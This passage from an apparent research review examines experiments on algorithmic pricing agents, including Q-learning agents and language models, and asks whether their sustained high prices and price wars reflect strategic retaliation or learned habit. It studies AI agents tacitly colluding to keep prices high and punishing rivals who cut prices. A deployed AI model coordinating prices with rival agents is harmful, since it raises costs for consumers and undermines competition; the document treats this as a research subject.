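In games between people, the disputed behavior is usually reciprocity, or returning a favor or an injury. Someone may return a favor to earn more favors later, or because they think favors should be returned. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, separated these motives by having each person choose what to do if the game would continue and what to do if it was about to end.

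Two players chose in turn whether to cooperate. They earned 22 points each if both cooperated and 15 each if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got 10 and the other got 33. After each period, the game continued with probability 0.6. Before learning whether the current period was the last, the second player stated what they would do in four cases: if the first player cooperated or did not, and if the period was the last or was not. The second player's responses to the same move could therefore be compared with and without another period to come.

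Of the second players' stated plans, 33% were to return cooperation only while the game continued, 6% were to return it in the last period too, and 44% were never to cooperate. So by this measure, most of the cooperation was strategic. Players cooperated at similar rates in control sessions, where they knew before choosing whether the period was the last, so asking for all four answers probably did not create the pattern.

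Still, players can respond to the end of a game without correctly calculating its consequences. The threshold formula for grim trigger gives (33 − 22)/(33 − 15) ≈ 0.61 here, slightly above the actual continuation probability of 0.6, so two players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, could not have sustained cooperation. A selfish player might still cooperate in the hope that the partner was not selfish, but this earned 48.0 points on average, compared with 48.1 for never cooperating. *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error* (Reuben and Suetens, 2018) went further by using games in which cooperating only while the game continued was a mistake for anyone maximizing their own earnings, and many players still did it. They may have been following a rule from ordinary life, where cooperation is usually rewarded in relationships that continue, and stopped following it when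 they saw the words "last period".

Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2011), in *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, found a similar drop in a game with more varied favors. In each period a computer drew a gain or loss of up to 100 for each of two players, with a total that was never negative. Both got nothing unless both accepted, so accepting a loss did the partner a favor. Among players who changed partners after each game and knew when the last period had come, acceptance of losses fell from 19.4% in earlier periods to 11.2% in the last. Among those who changed partners but did not know, the rate was 15.4% in earlier periods and 15.9% in the last. Players who kept the same partner for the next game showed no drop even when they knew, which makes sense because they would play together again.

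The researchers also measured how kind each partner had been. Kindness had a statistically significant effect on acceptance in only 5 of 121 individual analyses, about as many as chance would produce. But players whose partners had been kinder in the first five games tended to accept larger losses in the next five. In the published version, Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014) conclude that most sacrifices were forward-looking but that past kindness had a subtler influence.

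### Punishment that cannot deter

Punishment is closer to a price war, because the punisher gives up money to reduce someone else's. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) tested whether people still do this when the target will never find out. In the game, a player entrusted money to another player, who received a multiple of it and returned 0%, 25% or 50%. The first player could then spend up to 5 Swiss francs on punishment, and each franc spent cost the other player two. Each of 111 men made this decision in 54 games with different people.

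In the open condition, the other player would receive a letter about any punishment. In the hidden condition, the other player received no letter and did not know enough about the original amounts to infer a punishment from the final payment. The offense, the cost of punishing and the damage it did were the same in both conditions. In the hidden condition, someone who punishes only to deter has no reason to treat unfair players worse than fair ones.

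The men punished offenders even in secret, though they punished more in the open condition, where the offender would know. They punished less in secret when a computer had chosen the amount to return, so a dislike of unequal payoffs could not fully explain the secret punishment. The extra punishment in the open condition fits deterrence, but Crockett and colleagues point out that some people may have wanted the offender to suffer from knowing about it.

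Hidden punishment shows that the men had a reason to punish besides deterrence, but does not identify it. They may have been acting for a different result, the offender's loss. *Does suffering suffice?* raises the possibility that people follow a rule of thumb that keeps them punishing out of concern for their reputation even where nobody will know, which would be close to conditioned retaliation. The same ambiguity could arise with a pricing agent that retaliates when retaliation cannot change the rival's prices, unless the experimenter knows what the agent is trying to maximize.

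Asking participants about their motives did not resolve whether they punished for deterrence or retribution. They rated deterrence as more important than retribution, 3.06 against 1.75 on a five-point scale. Their deterrence ratings correlated with how much more they punished openly than in secret, but their retribution ratings were unrelated to how they punished.

Fudenberg and Pathak (2009), in *Unobserved Punishment Supports Cooperation*, varied when players learned how much others had punished them. Players in changing groups of four decided how many of 20 tokens to put into a shared project, and could then pay one token to take three from another player. In some sessions they learned about the punishment after every period, and in the rest only after ten periods. If players punished to influence behavior during those ten periods, the delay should have reduced punishment. Instead, the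 share of players who punished was about 12% lower when the news came immediately.

Players also kept contributing under the delay, giving 60 to 65% of their tokens, compared with 35 to 45% when the news was immediate. Fudenberg and Pathak suggest that players correctly expected others to punish low contributions. Punishments during those periods could not have created this expectation, since the players had not yet learned of them. The evidence that delay did not reduce cooperation is stronger than the evidence that it increased it, because there were only two sessions with immediate news and four with delayed news, and results differed widely between sessions.

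### Cooperating with computers

An experimenter can also replace the partner with a computer. In games where players contribute to a shared project, many people give more when others give more, and economists usually attribute this to fairness. In 2016 Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West kept the payoffs the same but told participants that their partners were computers. Participants showed the same types of behavior as with human partners, including matching the others' contributions. A computer gains nothing from those contributions, so matching alone is poor evidence of a wish to be fair. They attributed much of the matching to confusion about how to earn the most.

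Researchers still dispute whether confusion explains the result. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments with a quiz that participants had to pass first, and reported that at most 4% then misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) reply in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that in one of the new studies, 74% of participants still answered the original comprehension question incorrectly after passing the quiz.

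Contributions in public-goods games often decline over time. Fair-minded players might be retaliating against those who give little, or confused players might be learning that giving loses them money. Most experiments show participants both what others gave and what they earned themselves, so either could be the cause. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) reports an experiment that gave 616 people in Switzerland the two kinds of information separately, and concludes that learning mattered more. Similarly, a pricing agent that lowers its price after a rival's cut may be reacting to the cut or to its own lower profit.

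### The rule behind these designs

The best of these experiments change the result of an action but keep the same cue that might trigger it. They measure the first responses, before the agent can learn a new habit from experience. The agent also needs a way to know that the result has changed without trying the action again. It should not already have a trained response to that information, as people may have to "last period."

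Later responses from a frozen pricing policy are as informative as the first, but a language model that sees its price history has new evidence about the rival from its second response on.

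## Replacing the rival with one that does not respond

An experimenter can make retaliation pointless by replacing the rival with a script that charges a fixed series of prices whatever the agent does, much as contingency degradation makes pressing a lever pointless for a rat. An agent that cuts its price to influence the rival should then stop, while an agent following a learned rule for responding to the rival's last price should continue.

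### The procedure

The experimenter first trains the agent against an ordinary partner, or gives a language model its instructions, and then uses a forced price cut to confirm that the agent retaliates. Without this check, an agent that never retaliates against anyone would pass the test.

The script then replaces the partner. In the standard market, it could charge the monopoly price of 1.925 until the agent's price settles, drop to 1.66 for one period, and return to 1.925 for the rest of the test. This is the kind of cut that set off a price war before, but now the agent's prices have no effect on what the script charges next.

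In each period after the cut, the experimenter measures how much profit the agent gives up by retaliating. For the first response, the amount depends on what the agent expects the rival to charge. The agent's most profitable price is about 1.55 if it expects the rival to stay at 1.66, and 1.66 if it expects a return to 1.925, so any price below 1.55 gives up profit either way. Charging the Nash price of 1.473 gives up a little over 2% of the period's profit in the first case and about 11% in the second. Once the rival has charged 1.925 for about ten periods, an agent that keeps track of prices has little reason to expect 1.66, and any price well below 1.66 is costly.

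The test also needs two comparison runs. In one, the script never cuts its price, to check whether the agent prices low against any unfamiliar rival. In the other, a responsive script charges the same prices until the agent changes its own, and then reacts. If the agent retaliates only against the responsive script, the experimenter can attribute the difference to the rival's responsiveness rather than its unfamiliarity.

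### What the agent can find out

If the experimenter swaps the rival without telling the agent, the agent's first response reveals little about whether it models its opponent. An agent that predicts its rival's reactions will still be using predictions that suited its old rival, so it will punish just as a fixed rule does. Later periods are more informative if the agent can change its behavior during the test, because they show whether it keeps sacrificing profit on price cuts that do not influence the new rival. If the agent's table is frozen, they show only how long the rule holds the price down.

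A fairer version of the test gives the agent enough memory and time to try a price and see what follows. An early low price is then ambiguous, because a planner may cut its price to find out whether the rival will respond, though it should stop once it knows. A trial-and-error learner will also stop eventually, because the low price earns less, so it matters how quickly the agent stops. A planner may need only a few unanswered cuts to infer that the rival does not respond, while a Q-learning agent needs several visits to each table entry it has to correct.

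In the strictest version, the experimenter tells the agent before the test that the rival's prices follow a fixed schedule, which makes the agent's first response informative. This works for language models and planning programs but not for Q-learning tables, which cannot take in the message. An agent may also disbelieve the message or already have a trained response to it. Giving other copies of the agent a similar message about a rival that does respond would control for the effect of receiving any message.

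The agent must be told whether its rival responds to prices. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, describes an experiment by Normann and Sternberg in which people set prices against a tit-for-tat program. The researchers found no difference between participants who knew they might be facing a computer and those who did not. But a tit-for-tat program does respond to prices, so knowing that the rival might be a computer gave people no reason to stop trying to influence it.

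### Nine scripted rivals

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have run part of this design. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents in the standard market, each for 2 million periods, and then froze all 2,048 policies. They ran several tests on these same policies, including forced price changes, scripted rivals, rematching and an exact calculation of each agent's best reply to its partner.

They measured prices with a collusion index:

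index = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

On a scale where 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price, the agents averaged 0.67 with their training partners, or a price of about 1.78. Against nine scripted rivals, the trained agents' own prices averaged only 0.155, or about 1.54. The averages for individual scripts ranged from 0.12 against a rival that always charged the Nash price to 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price.

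These last two rivals are unresponsive, so the agents' prices can be compared with the static best response. The agents charged about 1.53 on average against the constant Nash price, when 1.47 would have earned the most, and about 1.57 against the constant monopoly price, when 1.66 would have. They raised their average price by less than 0.05 between the two cases, far less than the roughly 0.19 increase in the best price.

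Pricing at 1.57 against a rival fixed at the monopoly price slightly lowers an agent's profit, but it is not evidence of retaliation, because the rival never cut its price. The agents may have priced this way because they were in states they rarely visited during training. These runs cannot show whether the agents keep punishing a rival that ignores them, because that would require a script with a price cut to trigger the punishment.

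### Undercutting a grim-trigger rival

The audit also compared the agents' behavior against a grim-trigger rival with their behavior against constant rivals. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso noticed that this comparison fails if the test begins at random prices, because the grim rival then usually treats the starting prices as a deviation and charges the Nash price from the start, exactly as a constant Nash rival would. They therefore started each agent and its grim rival at the cooperative price and let them play for 50 periods.

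Of the 2,048 agents, 1,577 (77%) undercut the grim rival within four periods, and the rival then charged the Nash price forever. Those agents never returned to cooperation. The researchers also followed the 2020 procedure to train a small group of agents until their policies were stable, and four of the five they tested did the same. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso concluded that the agents have "no working model of the opponent."

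The result shows that these agents break a cooperative arrangement that the rival would have kept. It is much weaker evidence about whether they model opponents, because they could not have known which rival they faced. As in the two-price market, a grim rival looks exactly like a constant rival at the same price until it is provoked, so an agent with a frozen policy must treat the two alike. Every agent that undercut the grim rival would therefore have undercut that constant rival in the same period, and a well-chosen cut against a constant rival is profitable.

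Even an ideal planner might have cut its price. Suppose the rival is charging the monopoly price and the planner thinks it is constant with probability x and grim otherwise. At a discount factor of 0.95, keeping the monopoly price is worth 6.75 against either, as before. Cutting to 1.66 earns 0.4117 in every period against the constant rival, or 8.23 in total. Against the grim rival, it earns 0.4117 once and 0.2229 in every later period, or 4.65 in total. Cutting is the better choice if

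8.23x + 4.65(1 − x) > 6.75,

which is true when x is above about 0.59. So a planner that was 70% sure of facing a constant rival would be right to cut, and if the rival turned out to be grim, its behavior would look just like that of the 77%.

The starting price also matters. About 60% of the trained pairs had settled on a single pair of prices, and the others on a cycle. If the experimenter starts a settled agent at its usual pair of prices, against a grim rival that treats those prices as the cooperative ones, the agent will hold its price forever, because a frozen policy always does the same thing in the same state. It would appear to respect the grim rival's threat, but it will also hold its price against a constant rival, so this behavior is not evidence that it understands the threat.

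### Giving the agent a fair chance

An agent with one period of memory cannot see its own price cut and the rival's response together. If it cuts in period 1, the rival responds in period 2, and the agent sees that response in period 3, when its own period 1 price is no longer part of the state. Seeing both together takes at least two periods of memory, though a policy can work around this by using its own later prices as a marker, as the hand-written grim rule does.

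With two periods of memory, each state contains four prices, so there are 15⁴ = 50,625 states and the table has 759,375 entries, 225 times as many as before. The amount of random exploration that visited each entry about 20 times in the standard setting would leave most of these entries unvisited. Longer memory is therefore impractical for a simple table without much more training, but not for a language model that can read the last 100 periods.

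The agent also needs a rival that it can probe without losing much profit. A grim rival punishes a single experiment forever, so an agent that suspects a threat may reasonably never test it. A better responsive script would answer a cut with one period at the Nash price, then return to the monopoly price regardless of what the agent charged in the meantime. Against this rival, cutting once to 1.66 gains 0.0742 in the first period and loses 0.95 × 0.1146 = 0.1089 in the next, a net loss of about a tenth of one period's profit. If the rival is constant instead, the same cut shows that the agent can earn 22% more in every period. A patient planner would therefore have good reason to probe early and then treat the two rivals differently.

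An agent that has trained against both constant and forgiving rivals may learn a routine of cutting its price once, then raising it if the rival responds and keeping it low otherwise. This would be a more elaborate version of the habits that Akam and colleagues simulated, which use the latest outcome as a cue. The test therefore has to include rivals the agent did not face in training, such as one that responds only after three periods.

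### Rematching agents with strangers

Rematching also separates an agent from the partner it trained with, but the new partner still responds to prices. It tests whether the agent carries its behavior over to another rival or can use it only with its original partner.

When Calvano and colleagues rematched their agents in 2020, they switched off random exploration but let learning continue. The agents' profit index (0 at Nash, 1 at monopoly) fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. As the agents adapted, it recovered to somewhat below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

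Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, separated the effects of agents' existing policies from those of further learning. They used a similar market with 20 prices and varied the firms' costs. With learning off, agents that had not trained together priced at the Nash level on average, however long they played. With learning on but no exploration, high prices returned, but only after so many periods that Eschenbaum et al. doubted this would be feasible in a real market.

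Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then rematched their frozen agents in 2,000 random pairings and averaged the long-run prices over all 225 starting states. The collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and prices were below the Nash level in 7.4% of the pairings.

This agrees closely with the 2020 result, although one index measures prices and the other profits. If both firms charged about 1.53, the price that corresponds to a price index of 0.134, their profit index would be about 0.22. The price index of 0.669 likewise converts to a profit index of about 0.86. The immediate loss is therefore about the same in both studies, and the 2020 recovery came from further learning.

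These results support the view that the high prices are a convention between two particular agents. The agents may still have threatened each other, because agents that punish deviations can also fail to keep prices high with a new opponent. Suppose one agent uses grim trigger at a price of 1.78 and meets another that uses it at 1.85. Each treats the other's normal price as a deviation, and both charge the Nash price forever. In theory, many punishment schemes can support the same price, and Eschenbaum and colleagues found that pairs which had settled on the same high price responded very differently to a forced cut.

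Lopes de Moraes and De Losso checked whether mismatched prices explained the collapse by pairing agents from pairs that had reached the same price. The index was still only 0.138, so the problem was how the agents responded to other prices. But the index is an average over all 225 starting states, and it would be low even if the agents' threats were genuine. Two grim-trigger agents with the same high price would keep it only if both started at that price, and would charge the Nash price from the other 224 states.

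Success with unfamiliar rivals is not good evidence of retaliation either. Eschenbaum and colleagues also trained agents that could see only their own last price. In some markets, particularly those with higher costs, these agents learned to charge high prices, and they kept almost exactly the same prices when rematched with learning turned off. They could not have been retaliating, because their prices did not depend on the rival's, so each agent in effect faced an unresponsive rival.

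### Choosing a policy before meeting the rival

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, trained 1,000 Q-learning policies in pairs and sorted them by their earnings with their training partner and against a rival that played its best response to them. Each simulated firm then chose a type of policy and a learning rate before facing a rival it had not trained with. The researchers simulated the possible pairings for 10,000 periods and looked for combinations where neither firm would gain by choosing differently.

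When the firms had equal costs of 1, one such combination had a profit index of about 0.7. Both firms chose policies that had cooperated well in training but were easy to exploit, and combined them with fast learning. In another combination, the firms chose at random among several types, including policies that were hard to exploit, and the index was about 0.5. When one firm had lower costs than the other, cooperation did not last.

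Luo and colleagues found that the trained pairs had no credible threats, which are punishments that would be in the punisher's own interest to carry out. They also found that strangers could earn less than the competitive profit if they did not adapt. High prices between strangers in this study therefore came from the choice of policy and further learning, and are not evidence that the agents predicted each other's reactions. A firm that tests many policies and uses the one that does best with strangers has done some of the reasoning for the agent.

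In the same study, language models had to do some of this reasoning themselves. Some agents, using GPT-5 mini, were advised to predict the rival's strategy and then choose an approximately best response. After seeing a record of earlier play, they chose one of four prices in each of 50 periods. Agents whose record showed play against tit-for-tat averaged a profit index of 0.37 across the study's rivals, and they could sometimes restore cooperation after a long period of competition. Agents given the same advice but a record of play against a copy of themselves averaged only 0.15, so the advice to predict was not enough to produce the better results.

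### Language models against Q-learning agents

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) paired a language model with Q-learning agents that had already trained with each other. The language model was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. It saw the last 100 periods of prices. The Q-learning agent had a frozen policy in ten runs and kept learning in ten others.

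No run settled on a stable high price within 1,000 periods. Final prices averaged 2% above the competitive level against the frozen agents and 8% above it against the learning ones, compared with 22% for two copies of the language model. These figures are not quite comparable, because Keppo and colleagues used the lower of the two firms' final prices for the runs that did not settle, but the average price after the market had settled for the two language models.

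Keppo and colleagues suggest that the Q-learning agents could not interpret the language model's attempts to signal cooperation. But frozen Q-learning agents do about as badly with other Q-learning agents they did not train with. When the audit rematched them, the price was 1.53, about 4% above the competitive level. The failure may therefore not depend on a difference between types of algorithm.

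A frozen Q-learning agent has a fixed policy, but it still responds to its rival because its price depends on what the language model charged last period. The language model could in principle have found a way to influence that price, so these runs cannot show whether it would stop retaliating once retaliation became useless.

The published excerpts do not show clear retaliation. In one, the model wrote that it would hold its price at 1.59 to foster cooperation, even though the frozen rival's prices kept fluctuating. In another, it wrote that the rival had been holding at 1.51, and it lowered its own price from 1.59 to match. The static best response to 1.51 is about 1.49, so the model was still charging slightly more than the price that would have maximized its current profit. An agent that only forecast the rival's price could have made the same cut.

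Another experiment in the same study came closer to the unresponsive-rival design. Two copies of the language model competed, but only one could see the other's prices. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the agent that could not see its rival's prices settled on 1.60. The other agent tried 1.65 early on. The researchers interpret this as a test of whether its rival would cooperate, although the model's own explanation was mostly about demand. The rival did not follow, and the agent then began to undercut it and settled at 1.55, close to the static best response of about 1.53.

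An agent that probes its rival, finds no response and then takes the rival's price as given would behave this way. So would an agent that experiments with prices and keeps the most profitable one. The rival could also have reacted indirectly, since it saw its own sales and profits. It never cut its price suddenly, so the other agent had no occasion to retaliate. A small change to the experiment would be to script the rival to charge 1.60 and cut its price once.

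### Predicting a rival without adapting to it

Telling an agent that its rival will not respond helps only if the agent uses that information. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) tested this with language models in simple repeated games. They distinguish predicting what a partner will do (literal theory of mind) from responding well to it (functional theory of mind).

In one experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so the best possible score was 1 point per round and random play would average 0. Llama 2 70B correctly predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves but fell short of the best possible score by 0.97 points per round, about as much as random play would. If it had played the best reply to its own predictions, it would have fallen short by only 0.05.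 A simple table-based learner that started from scratch fell short by 0.08.

The researchers also put the opponent's actual next move into the prompt, which is close to the version of the pricing test in which the experimenter tells the agent about its rival. Llama 3 70B still fell short by 0.24 points per round, or by 0.15 when the prompt also stressed maximizing reward. It fell 0.17 short with the plans and insights that Fish and colleagues had used with their pricing agents. A model could therefore correctly state that its rival will never respond and still continue a pointless price war, so the experimenter would have to check separately whether it can act on such information.

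These models are now old, but newer ones have shown similar gaps in harder tasks. In *EnactToM* (2026), a test in which agents must coordinate in a simulated environment, Gemini Pro completed only 6.7% of the hard tasks, though it correctly answered 63.3% of the questions about other agents' beliefs on them. Coordination requires more than choosing a reply to a known move, so part of this gap may come from other difficulties. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a related gap between the beliefs they could decode from inside language models and the models' moves. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), treats such results as cases of a wider gap between knowing and doing.

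Riemer and colleagues had the reasoning model that Keppo and colleagues later used for pricing play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. The model fell short of the best possible score by only 0.07 points per round, a slightly smaller shortfall than the simple table's. Yet when asked to predict the opponent's moves, it was right only 63.7% of the time. Its stated predictions were evidently a poor guide to how it chose its moves, so an agent that answers questions about a rival incorrectly may still adapt to that rival.

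The same model did much worse when its partner responded to it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it fell short by 0.12 points per round against partners that always made the same move and by 4.79 against a tit-for-tat partner. The simple table fell short by 0.09 and 0.25 against the same partners. An agent that forecasts its rival's next move but ignores its own influence on later moves would also do well against the fixed partners and badly against tit-for-tat. In a pricing test, such an agent would correctly stop cutting its price against an unresponsive rival, and only the comparison run with a responsive rival would show that it does not forecast reactions.

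## Forcing price changes of new sizes, directions and lengths

Replacing the rival makes retaliation pointless, but it also takes away the rival the agent learned with. An experimenter can instead keep the same rival and vary the change that triggers the price war. The forced price can be slightly below, far below or above the usual one, and it can last for one period or many. When a change would otherwise profit the rival, an agent that retaliates to deter should respond strongly enough to make it unprofitable. It has no reason to punish changes that would lose the rival money anyway. A rule learned from past rewards may respond this way to some changes but not others.

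### What a punishment has to cost

Let π* be the profit a firm earns per period at the usual prices, π₀ its profit in the period when it deviates, and π₁, π₂, … its profits in the periods after that. The deviation does not pay if

π₀ − π* < δ(π* − π₁) + δ²(π* − π₂) + …

The left side is the one-period gain and the right side is the discounted loss from the punishment.

Suppose both firms in the standard market charge 1.78, so that each earns 0.323 per period. A firm that cuts its price to 1.62 for one period earns 0.355, a gain of 0.032. If both firms then charge 1.55 for one period, each earns 0.254, which is 0.069 less than at 1.78. Discounted to the period of the cut, that loss is 0.95 × 0.069 = 0.066. A single period of low prices therefore costs the firm that made the cut about twice what it gained, even if both prices return to 1.78 right afterward.

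Deterring a larger price cut does not always take a larger punishment. A small cut wins few customers, while a very large one gives up much of the profit on each sale. For an agent charging 1.78, the one-period gain is greatest when it cuts to about 1.61. Cutting to 1.43, the lowest price on the grid, earns slightly less in that period than staying at 1.78. A rival that matched its punishment to the gain from cutting would therefore punish medium cuts most harshly and could ignore the deepest one.

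### Cuts of different sizes

In 2020, Calvano and his co-authors forced every possible price cut on their trained agents. The table shows what happened to agents that had been charging 1.78. The gains are calculated from the demand formula and given as a share of the usual profit per period. The other figures are the averages they reported, with percentage changes converted into prices.

| Forced price | One-period gain | Rival's next price | Deviating agent's next price | Share of cuts that did not pay | Length of price war (periods) |
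|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | −1% | 1.54 | 1.56 | 99% | 5.9 |
| 1.51 | 7% | 1.54 | 1.55 | 98% | 5.7 |
| 1.58 | 10% | 1.54 | 1.55 | 96% | 5.7 |
| 1.66 | 9% | 1.54 | 1.58 | 98% | 5.6 |
| 1.74 | 4% | 1.54 | 1.55 | 98% | 5.6 |

The rival lowered its price by about 13% regardless of the size of the cut. The agent that had deviated moved to nearly the same price, raising its price after a deep cut and lowering it further after a shallow one. Agents that had settled at other prices behaved similarly. Their usual prices ranged from 1.62 to 1.97, but the rival's average price in the period after a cut was always between about 1.5 and 1.6.

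These price wars cost far more than is needed to deter a price cut. Calvano and colleagues report a loss of 3 to 4% of discounted profit, which equals 60 to 80% of one period's profit, while the most tempting cut gains 10%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a similar imbalance in their agents, with an average gain of 0.035 and an average discounted loss of 0.208. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of their pairs, and in the remaining 78 pairs the rival's response was too mild to make it unprofitable.

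Den Boer and colleagues objected that the 2020 results are averages, which could hide many sessions in which the rival did not lower its price. In the later experiment, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso checked each pair separately and found that the rival's price fell in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs, which largely resolves the objection.

High prices can also survive when the deterrence condition fails. In one variation, Calvano and colleagues let a third firm enter and leave the market at random. After a forced price cut, the other agents lowered their prices by less than 1% on average, and the cut was profitable in more than half of cases. The agents still earned profits more than halfway from the Nash level to the monopoly level, so something other than effective punishment was keeping prices up in that market.

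Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a more modern kind of agent, the soft actor-critic, which can charge any price in a range. It uses one neural network to choose a price and another to estimate what each price will earn. Learned punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable in only 36% of simulations. In the rest, deviations typically gained only hundredths of a percent, so the share of deviations that are profitable is not very informative without the size of the gains. These agents maximize average profit and do not discount the future, so the 36% is not strictly comparable with the figures for Q-learning.

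None of the cuts in the table was new to the Q-learning agents. Random exploration picks all 15 prices equally often, so a settled agent sees its partner drop to 1.43 for a period about as often as it sees a drop to 1.74. To test a new size, the experimenter would have to bar the partner from some prices during training and then force one of them. Barring a whole range of prices would be better with neural networks, because training on one price also changes a network's estimates for nearby prices. The network could then respond sensibly to 1.62 just by interpolating between 1.58 and 1.66.

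### One punishment for every cut

Game theory gives no support for reading the flat response as a sign that the agents do not understand what they are punishing. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, considered games with simultaneous moves and strategies that no player would gain by departing from at any point, including during a punishment. He proved that any course of play that such strategies can sustain can also be sustained by very simple ones.

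For two firms, these strategies need only three price paths: the normal one, a punishment for firm 1 and a punishment for firm 2. A deviation of any size by firm 1, including a deviation from its own punishment, starts that punishment from the beginning. In Abreu's words, there is no need to "make the punishment fit the crime." A punishment severe enough to deter the most tempting deviation also deters the rest, and the extra severity doesn't lower profits as long as nobody deviates.

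Abreu's result shows only that uniform punishment is sufficient, so it does not make the flat response evidence of a strategy either. Calvano and colleagues compare their price wars with a related scheme, the stick and carrot, in which a short, harsh punishment leads directly back to cooperation. Their agents punished less harshly than they could have and returned to high prices gradually. Random exploration kept setting off price wars during training, so excess severity did cost the agents money.

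The size of the deviation can matter when one player is able to respond before the period ends. Mailath, Nocke and White (2017), in *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, give a two-period example. In the first period, player 1 is supposed to choose an action that earns 0 for itself and 11 for player 2. It has two ways to deviate:

- It can take 3, in which case player 2 also gets 3.
- It can make a bolder move, to which player 2 responds at once. If player 2 gives in, each gets 6. If player 2 fights, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 5.

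In the second period, both players earn 6, both earn 4 or both earn 2, depending on how they coordinate. They earn 6 if player 1 behaved as it should, which gives player 1 a total of 6.

If player 2 gave in to the bold move, player 1 would end with at least 6 + 2 = 8, so the threat of a bad second period is not enough and player 2 has to fight. Player 2 will fight only if fighting leads to 4 in the second period and giving in leads to 2, because it then gets 5 + 4 = 9 from fighting and 6 + 2 = 8 from giving in. Player 1's bold move now earns 1 + 4 = 5 and is unprofitable. But the milder deviation has to be followed by 2, since it would earn 3 + 4 = 7 if it were followed by 4, so the two deviations need different punishments.

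Mailath and colleagues note that such details matter only when players are impatient. In the standard market, firms also set prices simultaneously, so Abreu's result applies. If a fast seller can respond to a cut within the same period, an experimenter should be less ready to assume that one punishment suffices for every cut.

### A price left over from early training

The flat response may also have a much simpler cause. Den Boer and colleagues calculated that the most profitable price against a rival that picks from the grid at random is 1.58. Calvano and his co-authors initially filled each agent's table with the profits it would earn against such a rival, so every agent began training with 1.58 as its highest-valued price in every state. Much of what the agents learned about unusual price pairs also came from early in training, when their partners still chose mostly at random.

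An agent might therefore charge about 1.58 after any unfamiliar pair of prices, whether or not its partner had undercut it. The observed punishment price of 1.54 is one grid step lower. It is also almost exactly what the agents of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso charged when they met strangers (1.53) and scripted rivals (1.54), most of which had not provoked them.

This explanation also weakens another argument from 2020. Calvano and colleagues found a 76% correlation between the harshness of the punishment and the agents' profits across learning and exploration rates, and took it as a further sign of genuine collusion. But they measured harshness as the percentage by which the rival cut its price. If agents cut their prices to about 1.55 whatever they charged before, those that charged more will make larger cuts, and the correlation will appear even if the punishment did nothing to raise prices.

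A price left over from early training can still deter undercutting. An agent that charges 1.78 after its usual pair of prices and 1.58 after every other pair is using a mild grim trigger. If its partner does the same, either one would gain 0.032 by undercutting and then lose 0.058 in every later period. Both threats would work, even though deterrence was not why either agent lowered its price in training.

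### Price rises

A firm that raises its price above the usual level normally reduces its own profit, so its rival should not need to deter it. If both firms charge 1.78 and one raises its price to the monopoly level for one period, its profit falls by 19% and its rival's rises by 22%, so the rival has no obvious reason to punish the increase.

Epivent and Lambin found that trained agents cut their prices even when a rival is forced to raise its price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso got the same result when they forced one agent up to the monopoly price. The rival's price fell in 960 of 1,024 pairs, from an average of 1.78 to about 1.51, and then recovered. They conclude that the response contains no information about the direction of the change.

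That is slightly too strong. After forced cuts in the same experiment, the rival's price fell by 0.30 on average, to about 1.47. If the two averages are measured in the same way, the rival responded less harshly to a rise, by about one step on the price grid. Calvano and colleagues reported that agents which had settled at 1.78 reacted most harshly to large price cuts and less harshly to rises. The direction of the forced change seems to affect how far the rival's price falls, but much less than one would expect if the response were meant to deter undercutting.

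In 2023 Calvano and colleagues replied that a grim trigger also punishes higher prices, and that the finding therefore does not show that the collusion is spurious. They are right, but their reply does not explain how the agents came to behave this way. They also call it puzzling that programs should learn by trial and error to punish price rises.

Part of the answer may be that each agent adapts to what its partner does next. Suppose agent B tends to charge about 1.55 in the period after it tries a high price. Agent A then does best by charging about 1.51 in that period, and once A has learned this, B has a good reason to keep its own price low. Each agent's low price is a sensible reply to the other's, so neither has to be punishing the other. If A instead expected B to stay at the monopoly price, charging 1.51 would give up about 7% of that period's profit. The experimenter therefore needs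 to look at both agents' prices after a rise before calling the response costly.

Epivent and Lambin also found agents that settled on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and punished deviations from them. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, this happened on a price grid shifted below the Nash price, where the agents punished upward moves toward it. When both prices are below the Nash price, a firm can immediately earn more by raising its own, so the punishment can deter a tempting deviation. However, it also sustains prices at which both firms earn less than they would at the Nash equilibrium. Epivent and Lambin say such behavior is admissible in equilibrium, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the agents retaliate in order to earn more.

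### Changes that last

Length is the feature of a forced price change most likely to be new to a trained agent. Once a pair of agents has settled, random exploration produces many one-period changes, but almost never the same wrong price five times in a row.

Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to charge the Nash price for five periods and found that the average price path had much the same shape as after a one-period cut. But the average path doesn't show whether the rival in a given pair kept its price down throughout or began raising it while the other agent was still undercutting. This matters because a lasting cut is profitable whenever the rival stops retaliating too early. A firm that permanently lowers its price from 1.78 to about 1.57 earns more per period than before if its rival's price settles above about 1.70.

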